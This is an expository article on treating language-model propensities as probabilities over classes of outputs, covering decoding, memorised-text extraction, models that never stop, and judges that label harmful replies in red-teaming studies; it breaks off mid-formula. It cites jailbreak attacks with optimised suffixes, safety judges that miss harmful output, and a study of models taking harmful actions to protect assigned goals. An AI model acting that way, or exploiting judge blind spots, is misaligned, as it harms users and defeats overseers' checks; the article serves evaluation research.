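# Stating a language model's propensities as probabilities over classes of outputs

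## Why a propensity belongs to a class of outputs and not to a single text

A language model's propensity is its tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing requests for help with a weapon, flattering the user, or inventing a source. Researchers usually state a propensity as a probability, as in "this model refuses 99 times in 100". But a model can word a refusal in more ways than anyone could list, and almost any particular wording has a probability close to zero. Researchers therefore usually assign the probability to the whole class of refusals, adding up the probabilities of its members.

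### From tokens to texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt and any text generated so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The finished string is the output. In their law review article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) distinguish two parts of this process that people often confuse. Training fixes the probabilities, and whoever runs the model then chooses a decoding procedure, a rule for picking tokens using those probabilities. After "Harry", a model might give "Potter" a high probability and "Truman" a lower one, and the decoding procedure determines which appears.

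The chain rule of probability turns token probabilities into a probability for a whole output. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an output of $T$ tokens, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and every token before it. A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

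The commonest decoding procedure is sampling, a random draw in which each token comes up with its own probability, so that the same prompt can yield a different output on every run. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the draw. The model computes a raw score $s(v)$ for each token $v$, and at temperature $\tau$ the probability of $v$ is

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{e^{s(v)/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{s(u)/\tau}}.$$

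At temperature $\tau = 1$, each token is sampled from the model's own probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 0.69 and 0.31, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.55 and 0.45. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes a fixed choice of the most probable token at every step, which produces the greedy output. The greedy output for a given prompt never changes in principle, but Lemley and Cooper note that a different numerical precision or different hardware can change which token is most probable.

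Evaluators like the greedy output because it takes only one run, but it may not be the most probable text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, prompted Pythia 12B, an open research model, with the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and looked for the next 50. The greedy output matched the original for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the output never returned to the passage. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step reproduces all 50 tokens in 16.2 percent of draws, and this continuation is more probable than the greedy output.

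### Why almost every single text is improbable

If the tokens of an ordinary 200-token answer have an average probability of one half (a geometric average, since the probabilities multiply), the answer has a probability of $0.5^{200}$, or about 6 in $10^{61}$. If the model refuses the same prompt 99 times in 100, and each refusal is about as improbable as that answer, the 99 percent is spread over about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ different texts. That is still a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{940}$ strings of that length that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows.

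A modern chatbot's answers can be quite predictable, so its tokens may average more than one half, but a typical long answer is still very improbable. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a "branching factor", the effective number of choices for the next token, which is two when tokens average one half. Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, cut this factor by two to five times overall, and by up to ten times at the start of outputs, from 12 to 1.2. If the factor stayed at 1.2 for all 200 tokens, a typical output would have a probability of about 1.5 in $10^{16}$.

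Even the most probable single text is a poor description of a model's propensities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a case in which the most probable next word has probability 0.45 at every step. Ten such words in a row come up about once in 2,900 draws, and a hundred in a row about twice in $10^{35}$. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which has a probability of about 6 in $10^{30}$. The class of sequences with between 41 and 61 heads describes the coin much better, since it holds about 96 percent of the probability.

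### Adding up the class

Let $A$ be a set of outputs picked out by a stated test, for instance every output that a given judge (a classifier, another model or a person) labels a refusal. In probability theory such a set is an event. The class probability of $A$ for the prompt $x$ is

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_{y \in A} p(y \mid x),$$

which is the same thing as the chance that one sampled output falls in $A$. The class may contain infinitely many texts, and the sum still cannot exceed one. Once the model, the prompt and the settings are fixed, the number is as definite as the chance of rolling an even number with a die, and it obeys the same rules. Refusals and non-refusals sum to one, and if curt refusals and apologetic ones do not overlap, their probabilities add.

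Two research groups studying harmful outputs both use the probability of a class of outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that a judge labels a sampled output harmful. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the sum of the probabilities of all harmful continuations up to a fixed length. Both groups also compared it with what the greedy output shows.

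Kapoor and colleagues gave four open models 100 harmful requests without trying to trick them. All four models' greedy outputs were safe every time, so a test that checks only the greedy output would rate the models equally safe. But the probability of a harmful continuation ranged from 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models to 0.211 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The estimation method follows only the more probable branches at each step, so these figures are, if anything, too low.

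Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 outputs at temperature 1 for each of 313 harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy output was harmful on 1.6 percent of the requests, but 74.0 percent of them produced at least one harmful output among the 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent. The Llama result shows that the class of harmful outputs has a probability above zero for most of these requests, which a single greedy output could not have shown. But 74 percent is not the model's propensity to answer harmfully, because a request whose harmful class has a probability of 1 in 10,000 will produce at least one harmful output in 10,000 draws about 63 percent of the time.

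### When wordings compete

The splitting of probability between wordings caused trouble in multiple-choice testing well before anyone raised it about refusals. A common way to test the early GPT models was to compute the probability of each listed answer as a string and take the highest. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explains how this goes wrong with a question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle, and only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of the probability for the right idea goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list. Similarly, GPT-3 picked "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but switched to "Canada" when "USA" was rewritten as "U.S. of A."

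The listed string is one member of the class of right answers, and its probability can be a poor estimate of the class's total probability. Holtzman and colleagues divided the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a short prompt without the question, such as "the answer is:", so that an option would not rank lower merely because its wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2 to 58.0 percent, but lowered it on the easier part of ARC, another science test, from 73.5 to 63.3 percent. They used the ratio to rank options and did not try to compute the total for the class. The ratio is not itself a probability, since it can exceed one.

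Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) define surface form competition in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. For each listed answer $\ell$, let $G_\ell$ be the class of all strings with the same meaning. Surface form competition is the sum of $P(G_\ell \mid x) - p(\ell \mid x)$ over the listed answers, which is the probability that goes to their synonyms. Nobody can write out every synonym, but the sum cannot be larger than the total probability of all unlisted strings, which anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute. If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Adding all of it to "puddle" would bring that option to 0.45, so competition cannot have changed the choice.

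This bound let them test whether competition explains the errors. They listed the options in the prompt and added one or two worked examples, which raised the probability of the listed strings. With two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5 percent of the answers from instruction-trained models. But accuracy did not always improve. It dropped substantially for OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, which had no instruction training, even as the probability of the listed answers rose. So competition does make a string's probability understate the probability of its class, but it explains wrong answers less well than the 2021 work suggested. Changing the prompt to specify the wording may also change how the model behaves.

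### The exception: memorised passages

A single string can have substantial probability if every factor in the product is close to one, which happens when a model has memorised a passage of its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) note in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that 50 tokens at 0.9 each give a passage probability of only about 0.5 percent. To reach 50 percent, the tokens must average nearly 0.99. Yet 43 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lies in 50-token passages that have at least a 50 percent probability under Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, when the preceding 50 tokens serve as the prompt. For *Sandman Slim*, another novel in the training data, the share is 0.12 percent. In a novel published after the training cutoff, no passage reached a probability of even 1 in $10^{15}$, apart from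 the copyright notice and popular quotations.

For strings like these it makes sense to ask how many tries a reader would need. Hayes and colleagues call their answer probabilistic extraction. If one draw reproduces the passage exactly with probability $p$, then $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one exact reproduction is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At 16.2 percent per draw, the chance of at least one reproduction is 83 percent after ten draws and 99 percent after 27. On 10,000 examples from the Enron email collection, greedy decoding with Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3 percent of the passages, and sampling with enough tries reached 9.04 percent. Repeated sampling was less likely to reproduce emails from outside the training data. Under the most permissive standard, a 10 percent chance of at least one reproduction, fewer than 1 percent of those passages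 qualified even after very many tries, compared with more than 5 percent of the Enron passages.

Even for memorised text, the exact string is too narrow a target. A copy with a semicolon in place of a comma is still a copy, and Lemley and Cooper observe that a model may concentrate its probability on a cluster of such variants. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore counts continuations within a few edits of the original, and finds memorised passages that the exact-match measure misses. These near-copies form a class of outputs, though a much smaller one than the class of refusals.

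### What a model says, the credence it states, and what it can do

A class probability is how often a model would produce outputs of some kind if someone ran it many times. This differs from the model's confidence that a statement is true, though the two are easy to confuse. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A model that must predict an unseen toss does best to answer "heads" in every run, which is right 60 percent of the time. Answering "heads" in only 60 percent of runs would be right 52 percent of the time. The class probability of "heads" should therefore be 1, although the chance of heads is 0.6. If the model is instead continuing a sentence about a coin toss, the frequency of "heads" reflects how people write about coins, and models lean towards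 "heads" for reasons unrelated to the coin. To get the 0.6 estimate, the user has to ask the model for the probability of heads.

Wagner and Abend conclude that there is no reason for the probability with which a model generates an answer to match its accuracy, since a model that aims at accuracy should always give its best answer, however unsure it is. Many studies treat this probability as the model's confidence and fault the model when the two don't match. A model that is supposed to mirror the opinions of a population should instead vary its answers in proportion to those opinions, so the frequency of its answers is the right thing to compare with a survey. A stated credence is also an output, so "60 percent" has a class probability like any other reply, and the model may write "70 percent" on the next run.

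A model's propensity to do something differs from its ability to do it. A model that declines to explain a poison in 99 runs out of 100 may be able to explain it, and a model that never solves a certain integral may attempt it every time. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by how they affect success. More capability never hurts on a task, while a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In the paper's example, the options are $10 for certain, a 1 in 2 chance of $30, and a 1 in 100 chance of $500. Very cautious and very reckless choosers will both miss the second option, which has the highest expected value, $15.

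They also object to reporting a propensity as a plain rate over a benchmark, because the rate changes with the mix of situations and combines tendency with ability. They instead treat the propensity as a position on a scale, which they infer from many tasks, and it predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. Estimates of propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone. The objection is a good one against benchmark averages, but it applies less to a class probability for one stated prompt, which describes how often something happens on that prompt and leaves open whether a stable trait explains it.

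Ability can still leak into it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) deals with this by factoring. Let $S$ be the class of outputs that resolve the task's conflict one way or the other, and $H \subseteq S$ the class that resolve it harmfully. Then

$$P(H \mid x) = P(S \mid x) \, P(H \mid S, x).$$

A model can have a harmful-output probability of 0.1 because it resolves the conflict in a fifth of its runs and picks the harmful resolution in half of those, or because it resolves the conflict in every run and picks the harmful resolution in a tenth of them. How often a model resolves the conflict doesn't depend only on its ability, since it may also leave the conflict open by asking the user a question. But if a more capable successor to the first model resolved the conflict in every run and still picked the harmful resolution half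 the time, its harmful-output probability would be 0.5 instead of 0.1.

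## The probability space of finite and endless texts

When text length is unlimited, the sum that defines a class probability still has a definite value, but it can miss part of the model's behavior, because some models have a nonzero probability of never finishing. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues worked out the mathematics for language models in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022).

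### Finite texts, endless texts and events

Let $\Sigma$ be a model's vocabulary, without the end marker. The set of finite texts, $\Sigma^*$, is infinite but countable, because its members can be listed from shortest to longest, with texts of equal length in alphabetical order. The set of endless texts, $\Sigma^\infty$, is uncountable, because any list of endless texts omits at least one. To construct a missing text, one chooses its first token to differ from the first token of the first text, its second token to differ from the second token of the second text, and so on. A run of a model produces either a finite or an endless text, so the set of possible outcomes is $\Sigma^* \cup \Sigma^\infty$.

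An event is a set of outcomes that has a probability. The whole space has probability 1, and probabilities obey countable additivity: for any finite or infinite list of events $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ that do not overlap,

$$P\Big(\bigcup_i A_i\Big) = \sum_i P(A_i).$$

The rule for adding probabilities applies only to events that can be put in a list. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin tossed forever. Each endless sequence has probability zero, yet some sequence must occur, so adding up the zeros would imply that 1 equals 0. The rule does not allow this addition because the sequences cannot be put in a list. They also point out that, under standard assumptions of set theory, no measure can give a probability to every set of such sequences while giving each single sequence zero. Some sets of endless texts are therefore not events.

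Every class of finite texts, by contrast, has a probability, because each finite text is an event and any class of them is countable. This holds even when it is hard to tell which texts belong to the class. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that no algorithm can sort all the sentences of arithmetic into true and false ones. The class of outputs that are false sentences of arithmetic still has a probability under any given model, even though nobody could write a judge that always recognises its members.

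Du and colleagues use cylinder sets to get from token probabilities to probabilities of events. The cylinder of a beginning $b = b_1 \ldots b_k$, written $C(b)$, contains every text, finite or endless, that starts with $b$. Given a prompt $x$, the cylinder's probability $P(C(b) \mid x)$ is the chain-rule product of the token probabilities along $b$. The probability of a complete text has one more factor, the probability of the end marker. If a model opens its reply with "No" 30 percent of the time and stops there in a tenth of those cases, the cylinder of "No" has probability 0.3 and the one-word reply has probability 0.03. By Carathéodory's extension theorem, the next-token probabilities determine exactly one assignment of probabilities to all the events that can be built from cylinders by complements and countable unions.

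### No distribution treats all texts alike

Suppose every finite text had the same probability $c$. By countable additivity, the total probability would be zero if $c$ were zero and infinite if $c$ were positive. The total must be 1, so no uniform distribution over the finite texts exists. The question "what share of all possible outputs is harmful?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies a distribution.

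Counting texts does not solve this problem, because the share that is harmful depends on the order in which the texts are listed. If one harmful text follows each harmless one, the share tends to one half. If one harmful text follows every nine harmless ones, it tends to one tenth, though both lists contain every text exactly once. Counting all strings of length $n$ and letting $n$ grow gives a definite limit, but the limit is useless because it is 100 percent for any fixed passage, harmful or not. Almost all very long strings are gibberish that contains the passage somewhere. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the share of strings that contain one particular token is 0.4 percent at length 200 and 63 percent at length 50,000. Similarly, the fact that infinitely many of a model's possible outputs are harmful does not by itself show that the model is unsafe, because the number of harmful outputs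 does not determine their probability.

A model gives each text its own probability, and these probabilities always concentrate on a finite set of texts. Amer and colleagues note that for any distribution over finite texts and any $\delta > 0$, some finite set of texts has a probability greater than $1 - \delta$.

### A one percent class of one-in-a-million texts

Suppose a toy model has two tokens, an ordinary one and a marked one. At each step it stops with probability 0.01, emits the marked token with probability 0.0001, and emits the ordinary token with probability 0.9899. Its texts average 99 tokens, and texts of fewer than 500 tokens have a total probability of over 99 percent.

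The most probable text that contains the marked token is the marked token alone, followed by the end. It has probability 0.0001 × 0.01, which is one in a million. Every other text with a marked token has further factors below one, so none exceeds one in a million. To find the probability that the marked token appears at all, split the class by where it first appears. A first appearance after $k$ ordinary tokens is a cylinder, and these cylinders do not overlap, so

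$$P(\text{marked token appears}) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 0.9899^k \times 0.0001 = \frac{0.0001}{0.0101} \approx 0.0099.$$

The probability that a reply contains the marked token is exactly 1 in 101, because the end comes first 100 times as often as the marked token does. No single text containing the token has a probability above one in a million, so a search for dangerous texts by their individual probabilities would miss how often the token appears. The total probability must be spread over at least 9,901 different texts, and is in fact spread over infinitely many.

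### Models that may never stop

Du and colleagues call a model tight if it ends with probability 1. The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) give a simple example of a model that is not tight. Its first token is heads or tails with equal probability. After heads it can only produce heads, and after tails it either produces tails again or ends, with equal probability, so the probability that it never ends is 1/2.

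That model fails because on one branch it cannot stop. A model can also fail when it has a chance of stopping at every step. Suppose it stops at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)^2$, so 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third. The probability that it is still writing after $n$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{t\,(t+2)}{(t+1)^2} = \frac{n+2}{2(n+1)},$$

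because nearly all the factors cancel. This is 0.545 after 10 steps and 0.505 after 100, and it tends to one half. The other half of the probability lies on endless texts.

Whether a model is tight depends on how fast the chance of stopping shrinks. Let $s_t$ be the probability that a text which has reached step $t$ stops there. Du and colleagues prove that a model is tight exactly when the sum of the $s_t$ is infinite or some $s_t$ equals 1. In the example the sum is about 0.645, so that model is not tight. With $s_t = 1/(t+1)$ the sum is infinite, and the chance that a text continues past step $n$ is $1/(n+1)$, which tends to zero. That model is tight, although the average length of its texts is infinite.

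Leaving out endless texts can make a class probability badly wrong. Take the model that stops with probability $1/(t+1)^2$, and suppose each token it emits has a 0.0001 probability of being the marked one. Summing over finite texts gives a probability of 0.04 percent that the marked token appears. But the model never stops with probability 1/2, and an endless text contains the marked token with probability 1, so the true probability is just over 50 percent. The probabilities of refusal and non-refusal also don't sum to one in such a model if both classes contain only finite texts. An evaluator has to count endless texts as a separate class or state every probability as conditional on the text ending.

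Du and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, are always tight. The vectors that enter the network lie within a fixed range, because the vocabulary is finite and the codes for position are bounded. An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average of the others, which cannot leave that range however long the text is. The remaining operations are continuous, so they also keep the vectors bounded. After a fixed number of layers, the scores for the next token are therefore bounded too, so the end marker's probability stays above some constant $\varepsilon > 0$ at every step. The probability that the text continues after $n$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero. Sampling at any fixed temperature above zero leaves the scores bounded, so the argument still holds.

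The proof does not cover networks whose output formula can give a token a probability of exactly zero. Some older recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time, are not tight. The proof also gives no value for $\varepsilon$. If a transformer always gives the end marker a probability of at least one in a billion, its texts end with probability 1, but they could still average a billion tokens.

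### What truncation and length caps change

The theorem applies to sampling from the model's full probabilities, but many people cut off the unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. Both rescale the remaining probabilities, and both can remove the end marker. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, construct a tight network that always ranks the end marker last. Any decoding rule that drops at least the lowest-ranked token at each step then produces an endless text with probability 1.

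Truncation also changes the support, the set of outputs with a probability above zero. With full sampling, a model of this kind has every finite text in its support. With truncation, whole classes can drop out, and the toy model with the marked token shows both effects:

| How the toy model's tokens are picked | Marked token appears | Text never ends |
|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 0.99% | 0% |
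| Top-k sampling with k = 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
| Full sampling, cut off at 100 tokens | 0.63% | 0% |

Greedy decoding produces an endless text here, and that text has probability zero under full sampling. The marked token's probability of zero depends on both the model and the decoding rule, and without truncation the token's probability is 0.99 percent.

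Real models run on like this too. Welleck and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, further on Wikipedia text, then gave it the first ten tokens of a passage and let it continue greedily. After 500 tokens, 37.91 percent of the continuations had not ended. A cutoff cannot prove that a text is endless, but the decoding method made a difference in small recurrent networks that they trained. Under full sampling, every continuation ended within 1,500 tokens, while greedy decoding left about 12 percent of one type's continuations unfinished. One remedy is to keep the end marker among the candidates at every step. Another is to build a rising probability of stopping into the network, which made every GPT-2 continuation end but worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 20.92 to 27.25.

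Newer models still have this problem. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. At low temperature, all of them got stuck repeating the same text. OpenThinker3-1.5B did so in 30 percent of its greedy responses, and raising the temperature largely removed the loops.

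In practice, a length cap ensures that every run ends. With a cap of $N$ tokens, the set of outputs is finite, and each beginning of $N$ tokens becomes an output with the whole probability of its cylinder. In the toy model, a cap of 100 tokens cuts off about 37 percent of texts. A class probability under a cap is therefore partly a probability of unfinished texts, so a judge needs a rule for classifying them.

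### When a beginning settles the matter

Once a banned word appears in a text, later text can't remove it. The class of texts that contain the word is a union of cylinders, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the shortest beginnings that contain the word, as in the toy calculation. The requirement that the word never appears is an example of what researchers who verify software call a safety property, which says that something bad never happens. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives Alpern and Schneider's definition, in which a finite beginning is enough to show that a run violates the property. For a guarantee property, such as "the reply names a source", a finite beginning is enough to show that a run satisfies it.

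Many classes that people care about are of neither kind, such as the class of replies that make a false claim and never retract it. A reply can make the claim in its first line and retract it in its last, so you can't tell from any beginning whether the whole reply belongs to the class. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, describes monitors with three verdicts: true, false and undecided. For this class, a monitor must remain undecided until the text ends. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets up the practical problem in the same way. The label "safe" or "unsafe" applies to the whole output, but the monitor has to raise the alarm as early as it can from the part it has received.

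Most classes mix the two cases, and Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Transducing Language Models*, show how to add them up. Let $Q$ be the set of shortest beginnings whose every continuation belongs to the class $A$, and let $R$ be the set of remaining members, which are single complete texts. Then

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_{b \in Q} P(C(b) \mid x) + \sum_{y \in R} p(y \mid x).$$

Their example is a rule that rewrites "bad" as "ungood", and the class is the texts that begin with "ba" after rewriting. The complete text "ba" belongs to the class, and so does everything that starts with "bat", but nothing that starts with "bad" does. So $Q$ contains "ba" followed by any letter except "d", and $R$ contains "ba" on its own. For the class of texts that make a false claim and never retract it, $Q$ is empty because a retraction could follow any beginning, so the probability has to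 be summed over complete texts one by one.

In the toy model, let the marked token be a false claim, and suppose that after making it the model retracts it with probability 0.005 at each step and stops with probability 0.01 as before. The claim appears in 0.99 percent of texts, and two thirds of those end before a retraction, so it stands at the end of 0.66 percent. A cap of 100 tokens also cuts off some texts before their retraction. Among texts that make the claim, this raises the share that leave it standing from 67 to 82 percent.

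A natural quantity to track as a text is generated is the probability that the finished text will fall in the class, given the tokens so far. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, show that if we knew this probability for every possible beginning, we could estimate the class probability with no sampling error. At each step, it equals the average of its possible values one step later, weighted by the probabilities of the next token and of the end marker. It starts at the class probability and finishes at 0 or 1. In the toy model, the probability for "the claim appears" stays at 0.99 percent until the claim arrives, then jumps to 100 percent and stays there. The probability for "the claim is left standing" starts at 0.66 percent and jumps to 67 percent when the claim arrives. It then stays there until it either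 drops to 0 when the claim is retracted or rises to 100 percent when the text ends.

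## Drawing the boundary of a class: judges, refusals and honesty

Every sum so far has started from a class whose members someone had already settled. In an experiment, a test settles them. The test is a rule $t$ that takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns 1 or 0, and the class for that prompt is

$$A_x = \{\, y : t(x, y) = 1 \,\}.$$

When researchers report "the probability that the model answers harmfully", they have measured the probability that a particular test labels the model's answer harmful. A different test changes which outputs belong to the class, even though the model's probabilities over texts stay the same.

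### Four kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a word list. It searches the output for stock phrases of refusal, such as "I cannot", and counts everything else as harmful, including empty replies and gibberish. A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. A model judge is a general-purpose chatbot that follows written instructions, called a rubric, to give a verdict or a score. People can also read the outputs themselves, but this is slow, so they usually label only a sample to check one of the other tests.

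*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to provoke harmful outputs. To judge outputs, 39 of the papers used classifiers, 35 used model judges, 14 used word lists and 13 used people, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none and 18 left the definition to the model that judged the outputs.

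Tests also differ in whether they take the prompt into account. "Yes, you can take those two together" is good advice about some pairs of drugs and could kill someone if the prompt names a different pair. OpenAI's moderation classifier scores the reply alone, so it gives both cases the same score. The classifier from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, checks whether the reply is a clear instance of what the user asked for. With a test like HarmBench's, the same text can belong to the class for one prompt and not for another.

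### From a score to a yes or no

Many judges return a score, and the researcher picks a cut-off that defines the class. Raising the cut-off can only remove outputs from the class, so the class probability falls or stays the same. Wan and colleagues applied two cut-offs to the same scores, which ran from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6 percent, and counting only 5s, a common convention, gave 1.3 percent. A different judge, which scored from 0 to 10, gave rates between 5.6 and 6.2 percent whatever the cut-off, because nearly all its scores were at the two ends of the scale.

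Human labellers also need a cut-off. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), labellers used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted anything from 3 up as harmful. Level 3 is a reply that gives some relevant information with heavy caveats. They judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count. Wan and colleagues' annotator used a similar rule for weapons and hacking, but for fake news required that the output could plausibly do harm, which excludes an obvious joke. Both sets of labels are reasonable, but they define different classes.

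### How far judges disagree

Wan and colleagues ran eight tests on the same 1,040 replies. They got the replies by putting 520 harmful requests to each of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with a string of optimised characters appended to each request as an attack. One of the researchers labelled every reply by hand and found 48 harmful ones. The table compares four of the tests with those labels.

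| Test | Harmful replies found (of 48) | Harmless replies flagged (of 992) | Rate it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's classifier) | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |
| Hand labels | 48 | 0 | 4.6% |

OpenAI's classifier comes closest to the hand-labelled rate of harmful replies, though it found barely a quarter of them. The harmless replies it wrongly flagged happened to offset the harmful ones it missed. A rate close to the hand-labelled one is therefore weak evidence that a test picks out the right texts.

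The errors no longer cancel when models are compared. By the hand labels, Llama-2 answered harmfully 4.2 percent of the time and Llama-3 5.0 percent, which is no real difference. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4 and 1.9 percent, and OpenAI's gave 3.5 and 7.7 percent, so Llama-3 would look safer than Llama-2 by the first classifier and more dangerous by the second. (The HarmBench gap could still be chance, after allowing for the number of comparisons.) The HarmBench classifier missed 14 of Llama-3's harmful replies to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the annotator considered harmless, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A single annotator supplied all the labels, and the two models are old, but anyone can check these errors by reading the replies.

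*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports worse results. It compares four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from four models under several attacks, and on a balanced subset the judges did little better than chance. On replies to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45 percent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. However, another judge had already flagged every output in the set, which excluded easy cases such as flat refusals. The figures therefore describe accuracy on doubtful cases and would be much higher on ordinary traffic. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs harmful. Adding more judges didn't reliably help, because on several requests the judges were almost unanimous and wrong.

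In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of the outputs, and the share of harmful ones that a judge missed rose by as much as 0.24. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), model judges are fairly good at spotting explicit harm such as violence and poor at spotting bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. A measured propensity for violent output therefore deserves more trust than one for reckless investment advice, even when the same judge produced both.

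### What judge error does to a rare class

Suppose for now that the human labels are correct. Two numbers describe a judge. Its sensitivity $s$ is the probability that it flags an output that belongs to the class, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the probability that it flags one that doesn't. (Specificity, which many papers report instead, is $1 - f$.) If the true class probability is $p$, a flagged output is either a member that the judge caught, with probability $sp$, or a non-member that it flagged by mistake, with probability $f(1-p)$. The rate the judge reports is therefore

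$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Take a class with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and a judge that catches 90 percent of members and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everything else. Then

$$q = 0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.9999 = 0.00109,$$

which is about eleven times the truth. Only 8 percent of the flagged outputs are harmful. If the class were empty, the reported rate would still be 0.001.

That judge is far better than most. In the table, Llama Guard 3 has a sensitivity of 94 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent. If those rates carried over to a class with probability 1 in 10,000, it would report a probability of about 2 percent, roughly two hundred times too high. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting violent crime, states that for at least half of the flags to be right, the ratio of sensitivity to false-positive rate, $s/f$, must be at least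 $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the base rate. That minimum is 99 at a base rate of 1 percent and 9,999 at 1 in 10,000. The judge in the example has a ratio of 900, and Llama Guard 3 has a ratio of about 47.

False positives matter more when researchers draw many outputs per prompt and ask whether the judge flags any of them. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, 10,000 harmless outputs produce ten false flags on average, so nearly every prompt would seem to have a harmful output. In the 10,000-draw experiment by Angell and colleagues, 82 percent of requests to Olmo-3-7B had no flagged output, so false flags on those requests must have been much rarer than 1 in 1,000. Attacks that resample until a judge flags something are more vulnerable to false positives. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, such an attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the rate was multiplied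 by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

When a judge has few false positives and many misses, the reported rate is too low. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes such a judge and concludes that its measured prevalence of 10.91 percent means "at least 10.91 percent". That is slightly too strong, because the false-positive rate could have been as high as 1.5 percent, which would allow a true rate of about 9.6 percent. The difference hardly matters for a class this common, but if only 1 in 10,000 outputs belonged to the class, nearly all flags would be false positives at that rate.

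### Correcting for the judge

If $s$ and $f$ are known, the formula can be solved for $p$:

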